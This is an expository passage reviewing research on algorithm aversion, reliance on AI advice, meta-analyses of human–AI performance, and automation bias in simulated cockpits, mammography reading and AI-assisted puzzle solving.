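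The experts in both experiments discounted advice too heavily, because they didn't know better than the adviser, or not by as much as they thought. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (2023) cites two workplace studies with similar findings. In one, sales agents were more averse to algorithms the more familiar and confident they were with a task. The other compared experienced radiologists with emergency physicians who had less practice at reading chest X-rays, and its results suggested that aversion may grow with experience.

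The paper's own experiment did not find that familiarity with a task mattered. Its 143 participants were no more or less willing to use an algorithm for everyday activities, such as driving or choosing a recipe, than for tasks few of them had done, such as evaluating a brain scan or a criminal case file. But familiarity with an everyday activity does not give someone a professional reputation to defend, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

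### The kind of task

Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann argued in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019) that people's willingness to use an algorithm depends on whether a task seems objective or subjective. Objective tasks involve measurable facts, while subjective tasks are open to interpretation and seem to call for intuition or personal opinion. In four online experiments with over 1,400 participants and two field studies with over 56,000 online consumers, people trusted and used algorithms less for tasks they saw as subjective. They believed, often mistakenly, that algorithms lack the abilities such tasks require.

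Castelo and colleagues could also make a task seem more objective by presenting it as one that benefits from measurement, and people then trusted the algorithm more. For subjective tasks, it also helped to describe algorithms as more human-like in their grasp of emotion. Whether people see a task as objective or subjective therefore depends partly on how a company or government department presents it. Assessing whether someone is likely to repay a loan, for instance, can be presented as a calculation or as a judgment of character.

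Logg and colleagues' results are consistent with this account, even though their participants favored algorithmic advice when forecasting romantic attraction. The participants were predicting a number that somebody else had given, so the question had an objective answer although the topic was subjective.

The theory fits one detail of Dietvorst and colleagues' results better. When asked to compare themselves with the model on particular skills, participants who had forecast students' success thought they were better at treating each student individually and at detecting exceptions, while those who had ranked states by number of airline passengers claimed no such advantage. The aversion was also much stronger in the student task. But the experiments differed in other ways too. The model outperformed participants by more in the airline experiments, which used online workers instead of people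 in a university laboratory.

The difficulty of a task also affects how much people rely on a machine's advice. In three online experiments, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, asked people to estimate how many people were in a photograph and gave them advice said to come from either an algorithm or a crowd of their peers. As the photographs became harder to judge, participants relied more on the algorithm relative to the crowd. The effect remained after controlling for the quality of the advice and participants' accuracy and skill with numbers.

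A hard counting task favours a machine because people's own guesses are plainly unreliable and they expect computers to count well. The result may therefore not carry over to difficult moral or personal questions. In one experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues made a forecasting bonus easier to earn by widening the target from five percentiles to 20. Participants became more confident in their own forecasts and less likely to choose the model, although their confidence in the model stayed much the same.

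Bogert and colleagues also found that people discounted inaccurate advice more heavily when it was labeled as an algorithm's than when equally inaccurate advice was labeled as the crowd's. This resembles Dietvorst and colleagues' finding about mistakes, although here people had to notice for themselves that the advice looked wrong. Algorithm appreciation therefore does not mean that people accept whatever a machine produces. They seem to hold the algorithm to a higher standard than the crowd, so their use of its advice depends more on how plausible it looks.

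### What people prefer and what moves them

The psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes asked people whether they preferred advice from a human or an AI, then measured how the same people reacted to advice. Their three experiments, published in the *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* in November 2026, involved more than 1,250 people, according to the Russian news report *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?") (Antipov, 2026). Most participants said they would rather get financial advice from a human. They then made a provisional investment with real money at stake, received advice from a human or an AI, assigned at random, and chose a final amount.

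Most people's preference had little effect on how they used the advice. In all three experiments, participants changed their investments about as much after AI advice as after human advice. One experiment also measured trust, and participants who trusted AI less were more likely to prefer a human adviser, but their low trust did not make them less responsive to the AI's advice. This experiment showed the gap between attitude and reliance that Lee and See described.

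Musso and Kappes (2023) gave an earlier account of the research in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*. They reported two experiments of the same design, one with 138 people who played 32 rounds and one with 578 who played 26. In the first, participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 (a strong preference for an AI) to 100 (a strong preference for a human). The average was 56.78, slightly on the human side of the midpoint. The average weight of advice was 0.43. Most people could therefore have preferred the human without caring very much, which would make it less surprising that their preference did not change their behaviour.

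People who strongly favoured either humans or AI gave more weight to advice from the kind of adviser they favoured. The research's later conference abstract, also titled *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, therefore slightly overstates the result when it describes preference and the use of advice as independent. People's stated intention to take the advice predicted their behaviour better than their stated preference for an adviser.

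The discrepancy may arise because the preference question makes people compare two advisers, while in the game they have only one and must decide whether its advice seems better than their own first idea. Musso and Kappes also suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with whether a particular recommendation is useful. Worrying about unemployment or surveillance, for example, is no reason to think that an AI is wrong about a bond fund. The results show that sceptics are open to influence, but not that they rely on AI too much, because the researchers did not test whether the AI's advice was good.

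*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* reports a sharper version of the same split. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often than a professional's, but when they could freely choose an adviser, a majority picked the professional. The paper attributes this to people being unsure what an AI can do until they see its recommendations. A company would therefore conclude that its customers were averse to AI if it asked which service they wanted, and the opposite if it watched what they did with the advice.

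*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment with customers of a European savings bank. Some received investment advice from an AI alone, and others from an AI with a human banker who had the final say. Customers followed the advice more closely when the banker took part, especially when the investment was risky. The researchers found that this was mainly because the banker's presence made the advice more emotionally appealing, not because customers thought the banker had improved it. Musso and Kappes's volunteers were playing a game with an anonymous adviser, so a person's involvement may have been less reassuring.

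In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), a chatbot promoted one of two imaginary index funds. It steered people's choices more effectively than human advisers who had a financial incentive to promote the same fund, even though one fund was plainly worse and the chatbot sometimes promoted that one.

### Ethical advice, before and after reading it

Castelo and colleagues' theory suggests that people should be especially reluctant to trust a machine's ethical advice, because few tasks seem more subjective. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, took 20 questions from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' dilemmas. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, answer the same questions, and gave it one of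 Appiah's replies as an example so that differences in style would not reveal which answers were the machine's.

The first study had 187 participants, who did not know whether an answer came from the AI or a person. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, they were 100 online participants, 69 MBA students and a panel of 18 experts (academics and clergy). They rated the two sets of advice about equally useful. When they had to choose, 57 per cent preferred the AI's.

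The second study divided 642 new participants into three groups to look at how attitudes change when people can read the advice. The first group saw only the dilemma and said whether they would rather have advice from a human or a computer, and 72 per cent did not prefer the AI. The second group read both answers, knew who had written each, and picked the more useful one. In this group, 53 per cent did not prefer the AI's answer. The third group read both answers without knowing their sources, and 46 per cent did not prefer the AI's.

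Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, told the magazine that people's preference for a human answer falls a lot "because they see the quality of the AI". That is plausible, but the study did not follow the same people before and after, and it asked the groups different questions. The first group said whom they wanted advice from, and the other two said which advice was more useful. Somebody could want to discuss a family quarrel with a person and still find the computer's answer more useful.

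The comparison between the last two groups is cleaner, because both read the same answers and were asked the same question. The share who found the AI's answer more useful was seven percentage points lower in the group that knew the source. If the groups were equal in size, with about 214 people each, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. So once people had read the advice, its source had at most a modest effect on which answer they found more useful. The study does not show whether they would have acted on the advice.

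Some evidence suggests that AI advice changes people's moral judgments. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports on 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian (based on an act's overall consequences). Despite this lower trust, they tended to move their own judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological (based on duties or rules).

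## What the experiments show when pooled

Experiments on machine advice differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference explains why their results vary. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Researchers can then check whether the results vary with the task, the type of machine or how the study measured people's reactions.

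To combine a trust rating with a choice between two advisers, researchers convert both to a common scale, usually an effect size called d. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, calculate it as follows:

d = (average response to AI − average response to a human) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. Suppose people rate a human adviser at 4.5 out of 7 and an AI at 4.0, with a standard deviation of 1. Then d is −0.5, and the minus sign means people favoured the human. The ratings still overlap a lot. If they follow a bell curve, a random rating of the human will be higher than a random rating of the AI about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. Some analyses use Hedges' g, which is nearly the same but corrects for small samples.

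### Capability and personal treatment

Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies of 82,078 people. Under their capability–personalization framework, people should prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human at a task and see no need for attention to someone's individual circumstances. The pooled results fit this prediction. People favoured AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27) and favoured humans otherwise (d = −0.50).

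According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, and to resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, explains that people want others to see them as unique, and they think AI works by rote.

The supplement to Qin and colleagues' paper gives separate results for each combination of conditions. With eight outliers removed, they are:

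| | Personal treatment unnecessary | Personal treatment needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seen as less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

The need for personal treatment made a clear difference only when AI seemed more capable. When AI seemed less capable, people preferred a human either way. The researchers also sorted tasks by how analytical or emotional they were, but found no group for which people clearly preferred AI.

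The framework leaves a lot unexplained. Even among tasks that met both conditions, results varied so much that, if they follow a bell curve, people would still favour the human in about one situation in five. MIT Sloan explains that a group of coders, not the people in the experiments, rated the situations for capability and personal treatment. Each of the 93 situations got one score, but the same task can look different to different people. An official may see fraud detection as sorting records, while a claimant whose payment is on hold may want somebody to listen to an explanation.

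A fixed score for each task also cannot explain why people became less willing to use Dietvorst and colleagues' model after seeing it make mistakes. The task had not changed, and people still expected the model to do slightly better than they would themselves.

### A small reluctance on average

Li and colleagues averaged 287 effect sizes across all tasks, from 136 studies with more than 119,000 people, and found a small preference for humans (d = −0.15). Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, got a similar figure of −0.21 from 440 effect sizes. Results varied widely around both averages. The middle half of Li and colleagues' results ran from −0.43 to 0.26, so many experiments found that people preferred AI.

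The amount of power a machine has explains some of the variation. Li and colleagues found that people accepted AI less when it carried out a task itself than when it gave advice, by about a third of a standard deviation after allowing for other features of the studies. Zehnle and colleagues found a clear reluctance towards AI with extensive autonomy (−0.28) but almost none towards AI with limited autonomy (−0.05). People therefore seem to object more to machines that make decisions than to machines that aid them, so experiments on advice will tend to understate objections to machine decision-makers.

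People's preferences also depend on which human the AI is compared with. In Zehnle and colleagues' analysis, people preferred a human expert to AI (−0.27) but had no preference between AI and a non-expert (0.01). This helps explain Logg and colleagues' results, because the human advice in their experiments usually came from other participants. People may respond less favorably when an agency replaces trained caseworkers with software.

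Zehnle and colleagues write that resistance to AI is "often an artifact of how researchers study it". They found that it was twice as large when the same people responded to both AI and a human (−0.38) as when separate groups responded to each (−0.19), perhaps because seeing both invites a comparison. But Li and colleagues found no such difference after allowing for other features of the studies. Zehnle and colleagues also found no clear difference between field experiments and other studies, so the resistance is not simply a product of laboratory settings.

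The pooled results also cast some doubt on Castelo and colleagues' theory that people resist algorithms mainly for subjective tasks. Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.26 for subjective tasks and −0.19 for objective ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They found stronger reluctance in law and public safety (−0.45) and in social welfare (−0.40) than in operations and management (−0.12). The welfare figure comes from only 15 effect sizes, but it suggests that consumer studies are a poor guide to how people feel about software that handles benefits.

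The reluctance appears to be shrinking. Li and colleagues found that acceptance rose by about 0.02 a year, a rate that would close the average gap in seven or eight years. Zehnle and colleagues' average moved from −0.42 for studies published between 2015 and 2019 to −0.12 for those from 2020 onwards. Later experiments also tested or described newer machines, so people may have been responding sensibly to better AI. Zehnle and colleagues' studies stop in 2023, so they are weak evidence about attitudes to current systems.

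### Robots and software

Qin and colleagues found that people's preference for AI was stronger when the AI was a physical robot than when it was software. Other analyses found the opposite. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, combined 943 effect sizes from studies of customers. Their correlations convert to a d of roughly −0.34 for robots, −0.25 for chatbots and −0.21 for algorithms. Zehnle and colleagues put robots at −0.83, though from only 13 effect sizes. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism*, found that tourists were more averse to embodied or highly human-like AI. In very embarrassing situations the aversion weakened or reversed, because a machine does not judge people.

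The analyses may disagree partly because they measured different things. Gelbrich and colleagues included ratings of how warm and human-like a machine seemed, and robots did particularly badly on both. A customer can find a robot cold and still want it to carry their luggage. Gelbrich and colleagues also looked only at customer service, while Qin and colleagues covered a wider range of tasks. The robot advantage Qin and colleagues found comes from an analysis of what strengthened appreciation, rather than of average reactions.

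### Disliking advice and following it

Musso and Kappes's investors mostly preferred a human adviser but responded about equally to AI and human advice. If this pattern is general, meta-analyses should find that people's attitudes towards machines are more negative than their behaviour. Gelbrich and colleagues found this among customers, who thought machines less competent and less warm than human staff and were less inclined to use them. But studies that measured what customers actually did found no reliable difference.

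*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies in which the machine and the human performed equally well, and found a similar result. People saw the machine as less competent and less likeable, and held it less responsible for outcomes. But they relied on it about as much as on a human when the outcome was uncertain.

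Other analyses give a different picture:

| Analysis | Attitudes and perceptions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Gelbrich and colleagues (converted to d) | −0.27 for competence, −0.47 for warmth | −0.03 to −0.08, no reliable difference |
| Zhou and colleagues | Machine less competent and less likeable | No reliable difference in reliance |
| Zehnle and colleagues | −0.23 for studies without a behavioural measure | −0.14, not clearly different from the other studies |
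| Li and colleagues | −0.12 | −0.17, and clearly lower than attitudes after adjustment |
| Qin and colleagues | Stronger appreciation of AI | Weaker appreciation of AI |

Some of this conflict comes from differing definitions. Li and colleagues count an intention to use AI as behaviour, while Gelbrich and colleagues treat intentions separately and found them clearly negative. A participant who says they would rather not use a chatbot therefore lowers the behaviour score in the first analysis but not in the second. Only seven of Li and colleagues' 287 effect sizes came from real-world settings.

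The equality in behaviour is also less certain than it looks. Only about a tenth of Gelbrich and colleagues' effect sizes measured behaviour, and the margin of error includes a reluctance of about −0.2, close to their overall average of −0.26. Zhou and colleagues' evidence is stronger, because their statistical tests favoured the hypothesis of no difference in reliance. But matching the machine's performance to the human's removes one of the main reasons to prefer either.

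The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that seems to reverse the pattern. Bystanders, who evaluated advice without acting on it, rated AI and human advice about equally, but people who had to decide whether to follow the advice preferred it from a human. This preference weakened when the decision felt remote, for example because it had little personal relevance.

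The bystander result fits Meincke and colleagues' finding that the source of ethical advice had at most a modest effect on how useful readers found it. The result for people who must act is harder to reconcile with Musso and Kappes, though their investors could move partway towards the advice instead of accepting or rejecting it whole. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled experiments that measure such partial movement and found that information suggesting the quality of the advice was the only factor that uniquely predicted how much people used it.

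Differences in design can therefore explain much of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. Meta-analyses compare averages across studies, whereas Musso and Kappes compared each person's stated preference with their later choices. A pooled gap between attitudes and behaviour could arise just because the studies that measured behaviour used different tasks.

### Attempts to reduce aversion

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments that tried to make people less averse to algorithms. The average effect was small, at 0.23. Changing the circumstances in which people used the algorithm worked better (g = 0.55) than measures aimed at the user or the algorithm itself. The researchers recommend further tests of two such changes: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and presenting the task as more objective.

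Neither measure helps people tell when the algorithm is wrong, so reducing their aversion to it does not show that they rely on it appropriately.

### Whether people do better with AI

People's preference for human judgment would matter less if they used AI well when they had it. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

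Both results can be true at once. In the earlier example of a hundred cases, the person got 70 right alone and 78 with advice, but the machine got 80 right by itself. The relevant comparison depends on the options available. If the law requires a human to decide, an improvement over unaided humans is worth having. If an organisation could let the machine decide, it would need a reason other than accuracy to involve a person.

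The combination did worse than the better of the two when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54), but better than both when the human was stronger (g = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same interface, pool of participants and level of AI accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
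| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. That would explain the bird result, since a simple average of the person's and the AI's performance could never beat both. If so, human review helps least where the machine most outperforms the reviewer, which is where an organisation has the strongest reason to install the machine. The pooled averages do not show whether people lost accuracy by rejecting good advice or by accepting bad advice.

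The type of work mattered as well. Combinations lost accuracy on decisions with a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). They did better on creative tasks such as writing (g = 0.19), but that gain could have been due to chance. Giving people explanations or the AI's level of confidence made no clear difference. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive, but also too uncertain to show whether this works better.

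### Chances to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that these results are too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. They re-examined all 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. The typical experiment lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants found out the right answer after each case.

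In conditions without this feedback, combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.17). With feedback they tended to do slightly better (g = 0.12), although neither figure was clearly different from zero. When the AI also explained its answers, the difference was larger, with a clear loss without feedback (g = −0.31) and a probable gain with it (g = 0.30). Explanations may be of little use until people can check whether the AI's advice tends to be right.

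The reply identifies a real omission in the research, but it does not show that feedback would close the performance gap. None of the experiments randomly assigned only some participants to receive feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that test feedback directly. In the three studies for which they had case-by-case results, participants learned to follow a better AI only when the task gave them useful clues.

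Feedback can also backfire, as it did with Dietvorst and colleagues' participants. But those participants had to use the model for all their forecasts or none. People who take advice case by case can use what they learn about where a machine tends to fail.

Many jobs give people even less feedback than these experiments did. An official who wrongly refuses an advance to an honest claimant may never find out, and so will have no reason to treat the next referral differently.

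## Experiments in which the machine's answer is wrong

Researchers have few chances to see what people do when a usually accurate machine is wrong, so they plant the errors themselves. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment of this kind in 1999. Students flew a simulated aircraft with a computer aid that sometimes missed an event and sometimes gave a wrong instruction. The screen always showed accurate instruments, so the students could have caught every mistake.

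### Omission and commission in a simulated cockpit

In the task Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, each of 80 students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge moved into the red, which happened 100 times over eight short flights. Half the students had only the map and the gauges, while the other half also had an aid that announced events and recommended what to press. The researchers told them that the aid could fail but that the instruments were always accurate.

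The aid failed to announce six events. Missing an event because the aid missed it is an error of omission. The aid also gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and following one of these is an error of commission.

Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that students with a computer aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 3 per cent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The 65 per cent figure has no comparison group, because students without the aid received no instructions, so it can't show that people obey a machine more readily than a co-pilot who makes the same mistake.

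Students with the aid still did better overall. By Skitka's count, they handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for students without it. They got about 11 more events right among the 88 on which the aid was correct, and about six fewer among the 12 on which it failed. At those rates, the aid would have stopped helping once it failed on about one event in five. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which would be a poor assumption in a real cockpit, where a needless engine shutdown matters more than a missed radio call.

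Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which experienced pilots saw a false engine fire message on a warning display. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire they could check, but nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

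### Why people stop checking

Skitka and her colleagues suggested several reasons for these errors. The simplest is that checking takes effort, and a good aid makes most checks unnecessary. People may also share responsibility with the machine as they would with a colleague. People clap less loudly in a group than alone, an effect psychologists call social loafing, and a computer may count as another member of the group. People may also trust the computer's judgment over their own, as they would an authority's.

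Divided attention is another possible explanation, since the joystick task never stopped. But students with the aid followed the target no better than those without it and found the work just as hard, so any attention they saved by not watching the gauges did not visibly improve the rest of their flying.

Questionnaire answers give some support to the other explanations. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, as did those who believed it made them more accurate. But the students answered after the task, so some may have been finding reasons for what they had already done.

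The aid was right about 94 per cent of the time, both in announcing events and in its instructions, but the students' average estimates were about 81 or 82 per cent. They relied on it too much even though they underestimated its reliability, so telling them the true figure might have made the problem worse. Students who thought that it gave wrong instructions more often made fewer errors. Skitka's discussion interprets this correlation in the opposite direction, but the questionnaire asked how often the aid had failed.

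A person can make an error of commission by not looking at the instruments, by looking and deciding that the computer is more likely to be right, or by looking without taking in what they show. Button presses don't show which of these happened, which is one reason later researchers tracked people's eyes.

### Radiologists reading mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

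| Radiologists | Correct when the AI's rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group misjudged most of the 12 cases in which the system gave a wrong rating. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the system when it rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was, an error that can send a healthy woman for further tests.

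The ratings did not come from a real AI, so *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how doctors use deployed and simulated AI tools in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to medical practice. The table also compares cases with right ratings to cases with wrong ones, rather than reading with AI to reading without it. Some of the gap is therefore due to the right ratings helping, rather than the wrong ones doing harm.

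In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they examined the same cases with a commercial AI product that highlighted suspicious areas and gave each a score out of 100. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 cases in which it raised a false alarm.

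Among the cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71 per cent when they worked alone to 39 per cent with the AI. These misses were errors of omission, like those of the students who ignored their gauges. When the AI raised false alarms, readers did better with it than alone, the opposite of what happened in the cockpit. They correctly cleared 39 per cent of these cases with the AI and 21 per cent without it.

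AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI had highlighted three areas. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they worked alone, but only two did so with the AI. The researchers counted the AI's result as a false alarm, but its scores for the three areas were 35, 35 and 10, and the readers may have taken a low score as reassurance.

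Both results could also be explained by readers becoming generally more reluctant to call women back in the second round, which would have led them to miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. The AI round always came second, so the study cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of a second reading. Eye tracking provides weak evidence that the AI played a part. On cancers the AI missed, readers' eyes came to rest on the image 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 when they read without it.

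Nearly a quarter of the test cases were cancers that the AI had missed, a far higher share than in a screening clinic. The fall in sensitivity therefore measures the harm when the AI misses a cancer, not the overall effect of using AI. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the AI has highlighted the right place, but it risks missing a cancer elsewhere.

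### How far expertise protects people

Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found that training protected against an AI's errors much more than it did in the study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty trainee radiologists read written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI's estimate of the risk of cancer. Trainees in their first three years chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, 77 per cent of the time when the estimate was right and 45 per cent when it was wrong. Trainees in their fourth or fifth year chose correctly about 90 per cent of the time either way.

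The task may explain the difference. The wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, and the written cases already described the relevant findings, so a trainee who knew what they meant could see that the estimate did not fit. The researchers also asked trainees to rate their confidence in the AI's estimate on every case, which invited them to doubt it. Dratsch and colleagues instead began with ten correct AI answers in a row. Atman and colleagues had only ten trainees in each group, too few to rule out some effect on the senior ones.

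*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, the 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70 per cent did. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions on three of the cases. Patel, in a healthcare newsletter, gives average diagnostic scores of 73.3 per cent for that group and 84.9 per cent for the doctors whose suggestions contained no errors.

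The advice was sound in half of the first group's cases, so the bad advice in the other half presumably did more damage than the average suggests. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the result shows that the training did not fully protect them, but not whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

### Giving up "I don't know"

In many everyday uses of AI, people can decline to answer, whereas a radiologist has to give some rating and a pilot has to respond to a fire warning. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people still decline when an AI offers them an answer.

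In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could also write that they did not know or leave the answer blank. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, because a language model trained on online text would probably make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got the questions wrong almost every time.

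In the first experiment, people without AI withheld an answer 36 per cent of the time, while people who could consult it did so 6 per cent of the time. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers recorded in advance, and the figures were 44 and 3 per cent.

The remaining three experiments also paid some participants for accuracy. These participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by withholding an answer.

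| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Withheld: no AI | Withheld: AI | Correct: no AI | Correct: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, payment explained once | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, reminder at every question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI's answer shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

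When people were not paid, those with AI attempted more questions than those without it but gave only about a third as many correct answers. The AI must therefore have replaced some correct answers that people would have given on their own. It made little difference whether people asked for the AI's answer or saw it on the screen without asking. This matters because search engines now often show AI summaries that users didn't request.

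The first of these three experiments also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 30 without AI and 76 with it. Even among people paid for accuracy, average confidence was nearly twice as high with AI (74) as without it (38).

Under the payment rule, answering makes sense only if a person thinks they are more likely to be right than wrong. The published rates imply that people with AI lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with 8 cents for people without it. Both groups would have done better by leaving every question blank.

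Marcoccia and colleagues argue that, because the AI's record was poor, participants could not have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But participants did not know about that record. Several newer models, including GPT-5.5, often got all but the hardest question right, so someone used to a good chatbot had some reason to expect a good answer. Given an average confidence of 74, most participants were also right to answer under the payment rule. Their mistake was believing the machine too much. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested whether people give up "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right.

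### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. People can solve these puzzles by thinking harder, unlike a question about the colour of a film costume. In the classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

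In their first experiment, 238 people could consult a chatbot while they solved seven such puzzles, and another 121 had no chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short justification. People without the chatbot solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. People who could consult it solved 71 per cent when its answers were right and 32 per cent when they were wrong. People with the chatbot were also more confident overall, at 77 per cent compared with 65, although about half its answers were wrong.

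Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, in which people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step and stays in charge of the rest. They also regard AI as a third system of thought, alongside the fast intuition and slow deliberation that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous.

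People consulted the chatbot on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. The second figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give to such puzzles anyway. Somebody who had already decided on ten cents and then saw the chatbot give the same answer would count as having followed it. The researchers did not record people's initial answers, which RAIR and RSR require, so they could not separate these people from those the chatbot misled. The fall in accuracy from 46 to 32 per cent is better evidence that the chatbot misled some people.

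Researchers also can't easily tell from an answer how much thought went into it. A person who reasonably expects a chatbot to be good at arithmetic might deliberately leave the puzzle to it, and the results would look the same as if that person had accepted its answer without thinking. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is not always irrational. People who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed them less often.

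In a second experiment with 485 people, those given only 30 seconds for each puzzle solved fewer puzzles and consulted the chatbot slightly less often than those with unlimited time. There was no reliable sign that the time limit made them worse at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. If people use AI mainly to save effort, we would expect them to use it more when they are short of time. But typing a question also takes time, so a chatbot may not save much of it under a 30-second limit.

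### Learning from the machine's errors

Participants in these experiments mostly had no way of knowing how often the machine failed. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people this information by having them watch an AI tool attempt to draw ten diagrams from written instructions and fail on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

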